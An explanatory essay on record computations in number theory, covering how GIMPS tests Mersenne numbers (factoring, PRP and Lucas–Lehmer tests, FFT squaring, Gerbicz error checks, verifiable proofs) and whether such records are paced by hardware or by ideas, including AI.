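# Record computations in number theory: Mersenne primes, Goldbach's conjecture and zeta zeros, and what sets their pace

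## What are these record computations, and why might thinking not speed them up?

Number theory is the study of the whole numbers, and much of it concerns the primes, which are the whole numbers greater than 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves. Most of its famous results are theorems, but some are records of how far a computer has got, such as the largest known prime or the range over which an old conjecture has been found to hold without exception. Academics and volunteers have extended such records since the first electronic computers. The best known concern Mersenne primes, Goldbach's conjecture and the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The *frontier* of each is the point that the computation has reached.

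A Mersenne number has the form M(p) = 2^p − 1 with p prime, and it is a Mersenne prime if it is itself prime. The exponents 2, 3, 5 and 7 give the primes 3, 7, 31 and 127, but 11 gives 2,047 = 23 × 89, so a prime exponent does not guarantee a Mersenne prime. Only 52 Mersenne primes are known. The largest, M(136279841), has 41,024,320 digits and was announced in October 2024 by the volunteer project GIMPS (2024), the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search. It was still the largest known prime of any kind in July 2026, according to The Prime Pages' *The Largest Known Primes* (1994), a list that is still updated. Mersenne numbers dominate that list because the usual ways of proving a huge number N prime start from the factors of N − 1 or N + 1, and for a Mersenne number N + 1 is a power of two. By the end of November 2026, GIMPS volunteers had tested every exponent below 142,998,041 at least once,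 a little beyond the exponent of the record prime.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 = 3 + 7 = 5 + 5. Each such sum is called a Goldbach partition, and finding one is enough to confirm the conjecture for that even number. Nobody has proved the conjecture. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014), in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, confirmed it for every even number up to 4·10^18, a limit their computation reached in April 2012. Llorente-Saguer (2026) notes in *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* that this was still the peer-reviewed record in September 2026.

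The Riemann zeta function is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend from the values of s where the sum converges to nearly all complex numbers. The function equals zero at the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at other points whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. The imaginary part of a nontrivial zero is its *height*, and the lowest three above the real axis have heights of about 14.13, 21.02 and 25.01. Bernhard Riemann saw that these zeros encode information about the primes, according to *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (2022). The Riemann hypothesis (RH) states that all nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. International Business Times' *Claude May Have Solved A 167-Year Math Mystery* (2026) reported that RH was proved in November 2026. Before then, mathematicians could only check zeros in bulk. Riemann approximated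 three by hand, according to *A method for verifying the generalized Riemann hypothesis* (2024). In *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10^12* (2020), Platt and Trudgian accounted for all 12,363,153,437,138 zeros up to height 3,000,175,332,800.

### The claim

A machine has to carry out every step of these computations. The test that proves the 41-million-digit number M(136279841) prime consists of some 136 million squarings, each starting from the result of the one before. Finding a Goldbach partition of one even number does not prove that the next has one. The number of steps also grows as the records advance, so each further extension takes at least as much computation as the last. This is the basis for the claim that these records are *hardware-paced*, meaning that they advance only as fast as the available computing power grows, however clever the people running the computations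 are.

The case that more thinking would not speed up these records is strongest if it grants that ideas mattered in the past. On this view, programmers and mathematicians have worked on the programs for decades and have already found the large savings. The remaining improvements would be worth a few years of hardware growth at best. Even if a team of far better mathematicians took over the same machines, the records in ten years would be about where they would have been anyway.

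Some evidence supports this view. The Prime Pages' *How Fast are the Primes Growing?* proposes a "primal Moore's law", after the rule of thumb about the growth of computer chips. Over sixty years, the number of digits in the largest known prime doubled about every 46 months. The time needed to find a prime grows roughly as the cube of its number of digits, so the page infers that the computing power devoted to the search doubled every 16 months (a third of 46 is nearer 15). Because this figure is derived from the records rather than from a count of machines, a faster algorithm would appear in it as extra hardware. In *The Largest Known prime by Year*, Caldwell, the site's founder, says that progress after the first computer records was as steady as the increase in computer speed, but also that in the long run mathematics always determines how large a prime people can find.

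The claim matters outside number theory because it bears on an argument about how much AI could speed up research. If AI systems did a research group's thinking a hundred times faster, the research as a whole need not go a hundred times faster, since experiments and long computations would still take as long as before. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit: if a share s of the work can't be shortened, the whole can go at most 1/s times as fast. If s is 10%, the work can go at most ten times as fast. If s is 99%, as claimed for record computations, it can go only about 1% faster.

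The record for prime gaps, by contrast, is a proved bound, so a better argument can lower it at once. It is the smallest number B for which someone has proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most B apart. The record stood at 246 for about twelve years. Then, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026), Julia Stadlmann of Oxford lowered it to 240 on 31 August 2026, an AI system from the company Axiom Math lowered it to 212 on the morning of 3 September, and OpenAI's GPT-6 lowered it to 186 a few hours later. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) covers the same episode. The limit up to which Goldbach's conjecture has been checked did not change that autumn, and GIMPS volunteers kept finishing several thousand first tests a day.

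### What a record costs

A simple model shows how much hardware is worth in each case, and how much an idea could be:

compute spent = N^a ÷ E

N is the frontier, E is the efficiency of the program, and a is the *cost exponent*. Solving for N gives N = (compute × E)^(1/a), so ten times the compute multiplies the frontier by 10^(1/a). "Compute spent" counts all the work from the beginning up to N, as if it were all done at today's efficiency. The formula leaves out factors that grow only like the logarithm of N.

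For Mersenne primes, one test of M(p) takes about p squarings of a number that is p binary digits long. With the fast Fourier transform (FFT), the algorithm by which computers multiply very large numbers quickly, each squaring costs about p log p operations, and the whole test about p² log p. A search has to run that test on every prime exponent up to N. Near a number x, roughly one number in log x is prime, so the logarithm in the cost cancels against the thinning-out of the primes:

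Σ p² log p over primes p ≤ N ≈ ∫ x² dx from 0 to N = N³/3.

The compute needed to search up to a given exponent therefore grows roughly as the cube of that exponent, so ten times the compute multiplies the frontier by only 2.15. That would take GIMPS from exponent 143 million to about 308 million, where the numbers have about 93 million digits, still short of the 100 million digits for which the Electronic Frontier Foundation offers $150,000.

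The Prime Pages' *Where is the Next Mersenne Prime?* sets out a conjecture that about 1.78 Mersenne primes should be expected each time the exponent doubles. The tenfold effort raises the exponent by a factor of 2.15, slightly more than one doubling, so it should yield about two new primes. If the primes occur at random at that rate, there is roughly a one in seven chance of finding none.

Extending the check of Goldbach's conjecture takes far less computation. The program finds all the primes in a stretch of numbers with a sieve, which crosses out multiples. Then, for each even n in the stretch, it looks for a small prime p such that n − p is also prime. In samples near 10^12, Llorente-Saguer found that the program tried only about 15 primes per even number on average. According to *Goldbach conjecture verification*, the page of the project that set the record, a stretch of 10^12 numbers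 near 10^18 took close to 48 minutes on one processor core, and the time for a stretch of fixed length grows only like log N. The total time therefore grows about like N log N, so a is about 1. Ten times the compute would raise the verified limit from 4·10^18 to about 3.8·10^19, slightly less than tenfold because of the logarithm.

That exponent is specific to the method, and another program for the same problem can have a higher one. Llorente-Saguer's program runs on graphics processors, and the work its sieve does grows as N times the number of primes up to √N, which is not far below N^1.5. On one graphics card it reached 10^12 in 145 seconds and 10^13 in 3,246 seconds. Ten times the range took 22 times as long, which gives an exponent of 1.35 between those two limits.

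The choice of method matters most for the zeta zeros. To check the first N zeros, a program evaluates a real-valued form of the zeta function at somewhat more than N points and counts how often its sign changes. Odlyzko and Schönhage (1988), in *Fast Algorithms for Multiple Evaluations of the Riemann Zeta Function*, compared how many steps this takes with three methods. Euler–Maclaurin summation, used in every calculation of zeros published before 1930, needs about t steps for one value at height t. The Riemann–Siegel formula needs about √t. Their own method uses the FFT to prepare a whole block of neighbouring values together, so that the average number of steps per value grows more slowly than any fixed power of t. Since the number of zeros grows almost in proportion to the height, the total number of steps grows roughly as N², N^(3/2) and N for the three methods. The last rate is expected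 but not proven, because very close pairs of zeros could make the counting strategy fail.

| Computation | Frontier | Cost exponent a | Gain from ten times the compute | New frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mersenne exponents, all tested | 1.43·10^8 | 3 | 2.15× | 3.1·10^8 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 4·10^18 | about 1 | nearly 10× | 3.8·10^19 |
| Zeta zeros, Euler–Maclaurin | height 3·10^12 | 2 | 3.2× | 9.5·10^12 |
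| Zeta zeros, Riemann–Siegel | height 3·10^12 | 3/2 | 4.6× | 1.4·10^13 |
| Zeta zeros, Odlyzko–Schönhage | height 3·10^12 | about 1 | nearly 10× | about 3·10^13 |

### Where an idea can enter

The most modest kind of idea brings a *constant-factor gain*, which makes the computation a fixed number of times faster at every size. In the model it raises E, and since E and compute appear only as a product, this has the same effect as buying more machines. In 2020, GIMPS adopted a method that lets a computer testing a Mersenne number also produce a short proof that it ran the test correctly. Checking the proof takes less than 0.5% of the effort of repeating the test, so the project could drop its routine second run, and it expected its throughput nearly to double in the long run. With a = 3, a doubling moves the frontier 26% further. At the rate of growth that The Prime Pages inferred, ordinary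 hardware would have delivered the same doubling in 16 months. If ideas brought only gains like this, years apart, hardware would appear to set the pace of the record on any graph covering several decades.

A *lower running-time exponent* saves more as the frontier advances. Going from N^(3/2) to N saves a factor of √N, which is about 3.5 million for the 12 trillion zeros below the present frontier, before constants and logarithms reduce it. Odlyzko's *Supercomputers and the Riemann Zeta Function* reports that the 1988 method, when implemented, ran more than 100,000 times faster than older methods on zeros near number 10^20. Hardware whose performance doubles every 16 months needs about 22 years to gain a factor of 100,000. The lower exponent also makes later hardware more useful, since each tenfold increase in compute then carries the frontier nearly ten times as far instead of 4.6 times.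 But the exponent can't keep falling this way. Odlyzko and Schönhage called their running time "essentially best possible" for the strategy in use, which has to evaluate the function at least once per zero.

A new idea can also lead to a proof that makes the computation unnecessary. A proof of RH would cover every height at once, which checking more zeros could never do. Other proofs leave a finite number of cases to check by computer. Harald Helfgott's *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true* (2013) proves that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, using a theoretical argument for all sufficiently large numbers and computation for the rest. An existing check of the zeros up to height 3.06·10^10 was enough to cover odd numbers from about 4·10^18 to 1.2·10^27.

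Checks of Goldbach's conjecture and of the zeta zeros gather evidence for a general statement, so a proof of that statement can replace them. The search for Mersenne primes is harder to replace with a proof, because its goal is to find particular numbers. Even a proof that there are infinitely many Mersenne primes would not necessarily identify the next one.

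## How does the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search test a number?

GIMPS takes the prime exponents one at a time and tries to rule out each Mersenne number with as little computation as possible. A typical exponent is 136,624,207, which is slightly larger than the record prime's. According to GIMPS's public record, volunteers had been looking for factors of M(136624207) since at least June 2010. They found none, and in October 2024 a long test showed that the number is composite.

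Most of the work uses remainders. The notation a mod n means the remainder after dividing a by n, so 17 mod 5 is 2. A program that multiplies numbers mod n can replace each result with its remainder before the next step, so the numbers it carries forward stay below n.

### Looking for a factor

The quickest way to rule out M(p) is to find a small prime q that divides it. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* notes that any such q has the form 2kp + 1 for some whole number k and leaves a remainder of 1 or 7 when divided by 8, which narrows the search.

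The first fact follows from Fermat's little theorem, by which 2^(q−1) = 1 mod q for every odd prime q. If q divides 2^p − 1, then 2^p = 1 mod q. Because p is prime, no smaller power of 2 gives 1, so q − 1 must be a multiple of p. Since q − 1 is also even, it is a multiple of 2p. The second fact holds because 2^(p+1) = 2 mod q and p + 1 is even, which makes 2 a perfect square mod q. By a classical theorem, this happens only when q is 1 or 7 mod 8. For M(11) = 2,047, the candidates of the form 22k + 1 are 23, 45, 67, 89 and so on. The first, 23, is 7 mod 8 and divides 2,047.

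A program can check whether q divides M(p) without writing out M(p). It computes 2^p mod q by following the binary digits of p, squaring at each digit and then doubling if the digit is 1. GIMPS gives the example of testing 47 as a factor of M(23). In binary, 23 is 10111, and the five steps, starting from 1, give 2, 4, 32, 27 and 1 mod 47. The final 1 means that 47 divides 2^23 − 1. For the exponent 136,624,207, the same calculation takes 28 steps, on numbers that fit in two or three machine words.

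The difficulty is the number of candidates. About 550 trillion numbers of the form 2kp + 1 lie below 2^77, the limit that volunteers reached for this exponent. A sieve removes the about 95% that have a small prime factor or the wrong remainder mod 8, which leaves about 28 trillion to check.

GIMPS stops looking for factors when the next step would take more time than it is expected to save. The chance that M(p) has a factor between 2^x and 2^(x+1) is about 1/x, and each such step takes about twice as long as the one before. Going from 2^76 to 2^77 is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than about 1/76 of the time of a full test, or about 19 minutes for a 24-hour test. The fourteen steps from 2^63 to 2^77 together had about an 18% chance of finding a factor of M(136624207).

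GIMPS then tries John Pollard's P−1 method, which can find a much larger factor q = 2kp + 1 of M(p) if k is a product of small primes only. The program multiplies all the primes up to a bound B1 to get a number E, and computes x = 3^(2pE) mod M(p). If k divides E, then q − 1 = 2kp divides 2pE, so x = 1 mod q by Fermat's little theorem. Then q divides both x − 1 and M(p), and the program finds it by computing their greatest common divisor with Euclid's algorithm. A second stage allows k to have one larger prime factor, up to a bound B2.

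GIMPS used the P−1 method to find a 45-digit factor of M(17504141). Trial factoring would have had to go past 2^148 to reach it. P−1 could find it because the largest prime factor of its k is only 2,349,679. In September 2024 the volunteer Luke Durant ran P−1 on M(136624207), with B1 at 1,143,000 and B2 at about 1.08 billion, and found no factor.

### The two tests

At this point, M(136624207) had about a one in a million chance of being prime, according to an unproven formula that GIMPS uses. Only a full test could determine whether it was prime. GIMPS has two such tests, and both consist of a very long chain of squarings mod M(p).

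The first is the *PRP test*, short for "probable prime". If M = M(p) is prime, Fermat's little theorem gives 3^(M−1) = 1 mod M. Multiplying both sides by 9 gives 3^(M+1) = 9 mod M. Since M + 1 = 2^p, a program can compute the left side by starting from 3 and squaring p times mod M, and the result must be 9 if M is prime. *PRP test for Mersenne numbers* works through two small cases. For M(7) = 127, the seven squarings give 9, 81, 84, 71, 88, 124 and 9, so 127 passes. For M(11) = 2,047, the eleventh squaring gives 929, so 2,047 is composite.

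Any result other than 9 proves that M(p) is composite, although it gives no factor. A result of 9 does not prove that M(p) is prime, because a composite number could in principle pass. If the program started from 2, every Mersenne number would pass, prime or not, because 2^p = 1 mod M(p) and M(p) − 1 is a multiple of p.

The *Lucas–Lehmer test* does give a proof. It starts from 4, and each step squares the last term and subtracts 2, again mod M(p). For odd p, M(p) is prime if and only if the result after p − 2 steps is 0. For M(7) there are five steps:

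4 → 14 → 67 → 42 → 111 → 0

so 127 is prime. For M(11) the nine steps end at 1,736, so 2,047 is composite.

The test must take the remainder at every step, because otherwise the number of digits would double each time. In *The bad version of a good test*, Cook (2025) found that a program that left the division to the end got stuck after p = 19, while one that took the remainder at every step reached p = 9,689 before it slowed noticeably.

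The test works because of a hidden pattern of powers. Let w = 2 + √3 and v = 2 − √3. Their sum is 4 and their product is 1, so squaring w^m + v^m and subtracting 2 leaves w^(2m) + v^(2m). The term after n steps is therefore

S(n) = w^(2^n) + v^(2^n).

Suppose the final term S(p − 2) is 0 mod M. Then w^(2^(p−2)) = −v^(2^(p−2)), and multiplying both sides by w^(2^(p−2)) gives w^(2^(p−1)) = −1. Squaring this gives w^(2^p) = 1. Together, these equations mean that the powers of w first return to 1 at the exponent 2^p.

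If M were composite, it would have a prime factor q with q² ≤ M, and the same equations would hold mod q. Only q² numbers have the form a + b√3 when a and b are remainders mod q. The powers of w are never 0, so they must return to 1 within q² − 1 steps, which is fewer than 2^p. This contradicts those equations, so M must be prime.

Conversely, if M is prime and p is odd, then 2 is a square mod M and 3 is not. Raising 1 + √3 to the power M then gives 1 − √3, so (1 + √3)^(M+1) = (1 − √3)(1 + √3) = −2. Since (1 + √3)² = 2w, the left-hand side also equals 2^((M+1)/2) × w^(2^(p−1)). The first factor is 2 because 2 is a square, so w^(2^(p−1)) = −1. Reversing the earlier steps gives S(p − 2) = 0.

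The two tests take the same amount of computation, according to the documentation of GpuOwl's *PRPLL*, Mihai Preda's program for running them on graphics processors (GPUs). GIMPS used only the Lucas–Lehmer test until 2018. It now runs the PRP test first, even though the result is slightly weaker, because that test is a chain of pure squarings, which is much easier to check for errors. GIMPS then uses the Lucas–Lehmer test to confirm the very few numbers that pass.

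### Squaring a 41-million-digit number

The record prime, M(136279841), is 136,279,841 binary digits (bits) long, or about 17 megabytes. Almost all the computing time of its PRP test is spent squaring numbers of that size, 136 million times.

To square 34 by hand, one can multiply the digits in pairs: 3 × 3 = 9 hundreds, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 tens and 4 × 4 = 16 units. Carrying then turns 9, 24, 16 into 1,156. A computer can do the same with larger digits, which programmers call words. Testing the record prime meant squaring numbers of 7,864,320 words, each 17 or 18 bits long, and a single squaring would take about 30 trillion multiplications by this method.

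The FFT avoids this by treating the words as the coefficients of a polynomial. It evaluates the polynomial at millions of points, chosen so that they can share most of the arithmetic. At each point, the squared polynomial's value is the square of the original polynomial's value, so the program squares each value separately. An inverse FFT turns the results back into coefficients, and a last pass does the carrying. Squaring the number this way takes on the order of a billion operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than the method of pairs.

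An ordinary FFT multiplication wastes half its length on zeros. The program has to pad the input because the square of a number is twice as long as the number. Without the padding, the top half of the result would wrap around and be added to the bottom half.

This wrapping could be useful for a Mersenne number. Because 2^p = 1 mod M(p), a program can find the remainder of a long number by cutting off everything above the lowest p bits and adding it back at the bottom. An FFT without padding would do this if its words held exactly p bits in total. But p is prime, so p bits can't be divided into equal words of several bits each.

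Crandall and Fagin solved this problem in *Discrete weighted transforms and large-integer arithmetic* (1994). Their method cuts the number into n words of slightly unequal length and multiplies each word by a weight between 1 and 2 to compensate for the difference. The weighted words then act as digits in the irrational base 2^(p/n). The nth power of this base is 2^p, so the wrapping happens in the right place.

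The step from 67 to 42 in the test of M(7) shows how this works with two words. The base is 2^3.5, so the second word should begin after 3.5 bits. It begins after 4, so its weight is 2^(4 − 3.5) = √2. The number 67 is 3 + 4 × 16, which gives the weighted words 3 and 4√2. Squaring with wrap-around gives 3² + (4√2)² = 41 in the first place and 2 × 3 × 4√2 = 24√2 in the second. Dividing the second by its weight leaves 24, so the result is 41 + 24 × 16 = 425, which after carrying is 44 mod 127. This equals 67² mod 127, and subtracting 2 gives 42.

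The transform is now half as long, and the reduction mod M(p) takes no extra computation. GIMPS reports that the change more than doubled the speed of a squaring. As Preda explained in *Tell HN* (2024), a question-and-answer thread about his software, packing the words in pairs into complex numbers, which the FFT uses anyway, halves the length again. His program also arranges the 7,864,320 words in a 1,024 × 15 × 512 block so that a GPU can do many short transforms in parallel. Programmers call this a 7.5M transform, counting in units of 2^20.

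The words can't be much longer than 18 bits because the FFT uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded. Each coefficient of the square should be a whole number, so the program rounds to the nearest one. If the accumulated error exceeds 0.5, it rounds to the wrong one and the rest of the test is invalid. As one safeguard, GIMPS checks that the error stays below 0.4. An FFT can also use only whole numbers, an approach that *Using DFT's modulo a prime* (Montgomery, 1996) proposed on the project's mailing list. GIMPS's programs have mostly used floating point, though, because processors handle it quickly.

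According to Preda, one squaring takes under a millisecond on a GPU costing less than $500. A fast GPU needs about 24 hours for a whole test, or roughly 0.6 milliseconds per squaring. GIMPS tells new volunteers to expect a test to take about a month on an average home computer. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so adding machines doesn't shorten a single test, but it lets the project test more exponents at once.

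### Catching errors along the way

A single wrong bit anywhere in the 136 million squarings makes the final result wrong. Overheated memory, a GPU running at too low a voltage, or a software bug can cause such an error. GIMPS found that about 1.5% of Lucas–Lehmer tests that had seemed to run without serious problems gave a wrong result. The rate was around 50% for tests where the program had reported an error during the run.

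For more than twenty years, GIMPS checked for errors by running every test twice. The program reported the last 64 bits of its final number, and about eight years later another computer repeated the calculation and compared the result. To guard against bugs, each run first shifted the starting number by a random number of bits, so that the two FFTs worked on completely different data. This method was reliable but doubled the computing time, and an error in the first run could leave a prime undiscovered for years.

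Robert Gerbicz found a way to catch nearly all hardware errors during the first run. Write u(0) = 3, u(1) = 9 and so on for the numbers in the PRP test, each the square of the last. *On the Gerbicz error check* describes the method with a checkpoint every 1,000 squarings. The program keeps a running product R of the checkpoints so far:

R = u(0) × u(1000) × u(2000) × …

Squaring R 1,000 times turns each factor into its value at the next checkpoint, because the square of a product is the product of the squares. The result should be the running product up to the next checkpoint, without its first factor, u(0) = 3. So the program can calculate the next running product either by multiplying R by the new checkpoint or by squaring R 1,000 times and multiplying by 3. If the answers differ, there has been an error.

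For example, if the test of M(7) has a checkpoint every two squarings, the first three checkpoints are 3, 81 and 71. Modulo 127, the product of the first two is 116, and multiplying that by 71 gives 108. Squaring 116 twice gives 121 and then 36, and 3 × 36 is also 108. If a memory error had changed 71 to 72, the first calculation would have given 97 instead.

Doing the second calculation at every checkpoint would double the work, so the program does it only once per 1,000 checkpoints, or once per million squarings. Each check takes 1,000 extra squarings, and updating the running product between checks takes 1,000 multiplications, so the total overhead is about 0.2%. If a check fails, the program goes back a million squarings, which is about ten minutes' work on a fast GPU.

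The check doesn't work for the Lucas–Lehmer test because that test subtracts 2 at every step, so squaring a product of its terms doesn't give the product of the next ones. GIMPS therefore began using the PRP test for first tests in 2018. It estimates that the results are now more than 99.999% reliable, whereas a first test previously had a 1–2% chance of missing a prime. But the check runs on the volunteer's computer, so the project still repeated the tests to guard against faulty programs and forged results.

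### Proving that the work was done

The short proofs that let GIMPS drop the second run in 2020 came from cryptography. *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions* (Pietrzak, 2018) describes calculations that take anyone a long time but that others can verify quickly, for use in the design of a blockchain called Chia. Its example is a long chain of squarings. Preda saw that the paper applied to GIMPS, and Pavel Atnashev helped to adapt it.

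Suppose a volunteer claims that squaring x a total of T times gives y. To convince a verifier, the volunteer also sends the number m reached halfway. There are now two claims, each about a chain half as long:

- T/2 squarings take x to m.
- T/2 squarings take m to y.

Checking the two halves separately would save no work, so the verifier picks a random number r and combines them into a single claim, that T/2 squarings take x^r × m to m^r × y. If both halves are true, so is the combined claim, since squaring a product squares each factor. If y is wrong, at least one half is false, whatever m the volunteer sent. In the setting that Pietrzak analysed, the combined claim is then almost certainly false too, because the volunteer had to choose m before knowing r.

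In the PRP test of M(7), for instance, four squarings take 3 to 71, and the halfway number is 81. With r = 2, the new starting number is 3² × 81 = 94 mod 127, and the new end is 81² × 71 = 122 mod 127. Squaring 94 twice gives 73 and then 122, so the claim passes the check after two squarings instead of four. If the volunteer had claimed 72, the new end would have been 79, and the check would have failed.

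The verifier can repeat this step on the combined claim, halving the remaining work each time. After nine rounds, only 1/512 of the squarings are left, and the verifier carries them out. For M(136624207), this left about 267,000 of the 136.6 million squarings, which take under three minutes on a fast GPU instead of a day. Combining the claims adds fewer than 2,000 multiplications. With eight rounds, 1/256 of the squarings remain, or 0.4%, which is still below GIMPS's figure of 0.5% for a check.

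In practice, the volunteer and the verifier don't need to exchange messages. As Preda describes in *Proof Verification*, the program takes each r from a hash, a scrambled digest of the claim and the halfway numbers so far. Anyone can recompute the hash, but changing a halfway number changes r unpredictably. The volunteer can therefore prepare the whole proof alone and upload it as a file.

Preparing the proof also takes little extra work. After the first round, the program needs the number halfway along the new chain. This equals u(T/4)^r × u(3T/4), where both u's are numbers it computed during the original test, so it only has to save such numbers at regular intervals and combine them at the end. According to GpuOwl's documentation, a nine-round proof for an exponent of 100 million needs 6 gigabytes of temporary disk space. The finished file is much smaller because it holds only the final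 number and one halfway number per round, according to *PRP Proof File Spec*. For M(136624207), that is ten numbers of 17 megabytes each.

Durant submitted the PRP test of M(136624207) with a nine-round proof on 12 October 2024, and another volunteer certified it the same day. Under the old system, the second test might have come in 2032. GIMPS stopped handing out first-time Lucas–Lehmer tests in April 2021. Li and Gallot (2022) extended the proof method in *An Efficient Modular Exponentiation Proof Scheme* to tests that mix squarings with other multiplications, which immediately doubled the throughput of a search for another family of primes at the volunteer project PrimeGrid.

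Such a proof can sometimes be faked, although GIMPS says that it cannot. Hoffmann, Hubáček and colleagues point out in *Certifying Giant Nonprimes* that Pietrzak's guarantee requires a modulus with a special structure, which the numbers in prime searches lack. The simplest trick uses the number −1, whose square is 1. A cheat who knows the true y and m can send −y and −m instead. If r happens to be odd, the minus signs cancel in the new end, and the first squaring removes the minus sign in the new start. The combined claim is then true even though the original was false.

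If M(p) were prime, a volunteer could use this trick to report −9 instead of 9, and the project would reject M(p) as composite. Pietrzak and his co-authors describe the proofs in use as more or less a checksum against accidental errors. The practical risk seems small because the trick starts from the true result, so a cheat would have to do the whole test, discover a record prime and then choose to hide it. For Proth numbers, which have the form k × 2^n + 1, Pietrzak and his co-authors constructed a secure alternative with moderate overhead.

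### The prime of October 2024

Durant, a 36-year-old former employee of the chip company Nvidia, joined GIMPS in October 2023. He rented thousands of GPUs from cloud providers in 17 countries and ran Preda's software on them. On 11 October 2024, an Nvidia A100 in Dublin finished the PRP test of M(136279841) with a result of 9. The next day, an Nvidia H100 in San Antonio, Texas, completed a Lucas–Lehmer test with a result of 0.

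GIMPS still repeats the full calculation several times for a claimed prime. The Lucas–Lehmer test has neither the Gerbicz check nor a short proof. A bug could also affect every run of the same program, so the volunteers used four programs on several kinds of hardware, according to GIMPS. Aaron Blosser ran Prime95, which had found all the project's earlier primes, on Intel processors. Five people, including Durant and Preda, ran PRPLL on AMD and Nvidia GPUs. Serge Batalov ran Mlucas, by the late Ernst Mayer, on an Intel processor, and he and Durant also used an older GPU program, CUDALucas. All four programs confirmed the prime, and the Mlucas run finished on 19 October.

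It was the first prime that GIMPS found with a PRP test, which led to some debate about its discovery date. The project settled on 12 October, the day of the first Lucas–Lehmer proof.

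## What has moved the Mersenne record: chips, ideas, money or luck?

M(136279841) was the sixteenth record prime in a row for GIMPS. The last record from outside GIMPS was M(1257787), which David Slowinski and Paul Gage found on a Cray supercomputer in 1996. The table below lists the records since then, with the dates GIMPS gives and the processor used for each.

| Date | Exponent | Digits | Processor |
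|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1996 | 1,398,269 | 420,921 | Pentium, 90 MHz |
| Aug 1997 | 2,976,221 | 895,932 | Pentium, 100 MHz |
| Jan 1998 | 3,021,377 | 909,526 | Pentium, 200 MHz |
| Jun 1999 | 6,972,593 | 2,098,960 | Pentium, 350 MHz |
| Nov 2001 | 13,466,917 | 4,053,946 | AMD T-Bird, 800 MHz |
| Nov 2003 | 20,996,011 | 6,320,430 | Pentium, 2 GHz |
| May 2004 | 24,036,583 | 7,235,733 | Pentium 4, 2.4 GHz |
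| Feb 2005 | 25,964,951 | 7,816,230 | Pentium 4, 2.4 GHz |
| Dec 2005 | 30,402,457 | 9,152,052 | Pentium 4, 3 GHz |
| Sep 2006 | 32,582,657 | 9,808,358 | Pentium 4, 3 GHz |
| Aug 2008 | 43,112,609 | 12,978,189 | Core 2 Duo, 2.4 GHz |
| Jan 2013 | 57,885,161 | 17,425,170 | Core 2 Duo, 3 GHz |
| Jan 2016 | 74,207,281 | 22,338,618 | Core i7-4790 |
| Dec 2017 | 77,232,917 | 23,249,425 | Core i5-6600 |
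| Dec 2018 | 82,589,933 | 24,862,048 | Core i5-4590T |
| Oct 2024 | 136,279,841 | 41,024,320 | Nvidia A100 GPU |

GIMPS found two other Mersenne primes, with exponents 37,156,667 and 42,643,801, but only after it had found the larger M(43112609), so neither held the record. Some discovery dates are also a little arbitrary. A volunteer's computer reported M(74207281) in September 2015, but nobody noticed the message until January 2016.

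### The pace of the search

The record jumps whenever somebody is lucky, so a better guide to the pace is the limit below which volunteers have tested every exponent at least once. GIMPS has logged when this limit passed each million since 1997. By the cube law, raising the limit tenfold takes a thousand times the total work, so the dates show how quickly the total work grew.

Between 1997 and 2002 the frontier went from 1 million to 10 million, and the total work doubled about every six months. Much of this growth came from recruitment. The project grew from several dozen members in its first months to more than 1,000 by the end of its first year, and a server soon replaced the emails people had sent to request exponents. The doubling time then lengthened to 20 months from 2002 to 2012, 24 months from 2012 to 2018, and 41 months from August 2018 to October 2023.

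That last figure suggests that the search does not simply follow the speed of chips. GPUs improved quickly in those five years, and from 2020 the short proofs freed machines from double-checking. Yet in the thirteen months before October 2023, volunteers completed first tests at a rate about a third lower than in 2021, after allowing for the size of the exponents. The frontier depends on how much computing power people give to this search, which can shrink while the world's supply grows.

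GIMPS also publishes its throughput in trillions of floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s). One PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s. The October 2021 entry comes from GIMPS (2021), and the two 2026 entries come from GIMPS's home page.

| Date | Throughput (TFLOP/s) | Frontier (millions) | First tests per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2004 | 14 | 11 | – |
| Mid-2006 | 20 | 17 | – |
| Mid-2008 | 30 | 21 | – |
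| Early 2010 | 50 | 28 | – |
| Nov 2012 | 95 | 44 | – |
| Oct 2021 | 6,473 | 105 | 344 |
| July 2022 | 4,710 | 109 | – |
| March 2026 | 5,971 | 140 | 229 |
| Nov 2026 | 21,300 | 143 | 7,424 |

The project's throughput rose 68-fold from November 2012 to October 2021. If it rose steadily, the project's total work grew by a factor of 35 to 40, and the cube law would put the frontier near an exponent of 147 million in October 2021. The frontier was actually at 105 million, which takes only 14 times the work needed to reach the 2012 frontier.

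The mismatch arises because these figures are based on credit for finished work, not on measurements of the machines' speed. The server awards each result a set number of GHz-days, nominally the work that a processor core running at 1 GHz does in a day, and counts each GHz-day earned per day as 2 billion operations per second. The resulting figure can be far from the machines' real speed. GIMPS's *PrimeNet Activity Summary* (2026) listed the "actual" power on 3 January 2026 as 3,356 TFLOP/s, 448% of the "potential" power of 749 TFLOP/s. According to Prime-Wiki's *PrimeNet summary report*, the potential is what the active machines could do, and the actual figure ought to be well below it because most machines don't run all day.

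Trial factoring on GPUs probably accounts for much of the excess. *Top producers for the last year* (2020), a copy of a GIMPS ranking, lists BitMEX Research as the leading team, with 46 million GHz-days of credit. That was twice as much as the next team, and 99.6% of it came from trial factoring. GIMPS converts this total to about 250 TFLOP/s, although the GPU programs for trial factoring use integer arithmetic.

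First tests earn a small part of the credit. On the day in November 2026 when volunteers finished 7,424 of them, the total credit for all work came to about 1,430 GHz-days per first test, so a first test can't have earned more than that on average. At that rate, the 229 first tests a day in March earned at most 11% of that month's credit. The rest went to factoring, double checks and other jobs.

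### What the ideas were worth

Several improvements in mathematics and programming have a known speed-up, or at least a known limit on it. The last column of this table gives the cube root of the speed-up, which is the factor by which each improvement moves the frontier for the same effort.

| Change | Speed-up | Frontier |
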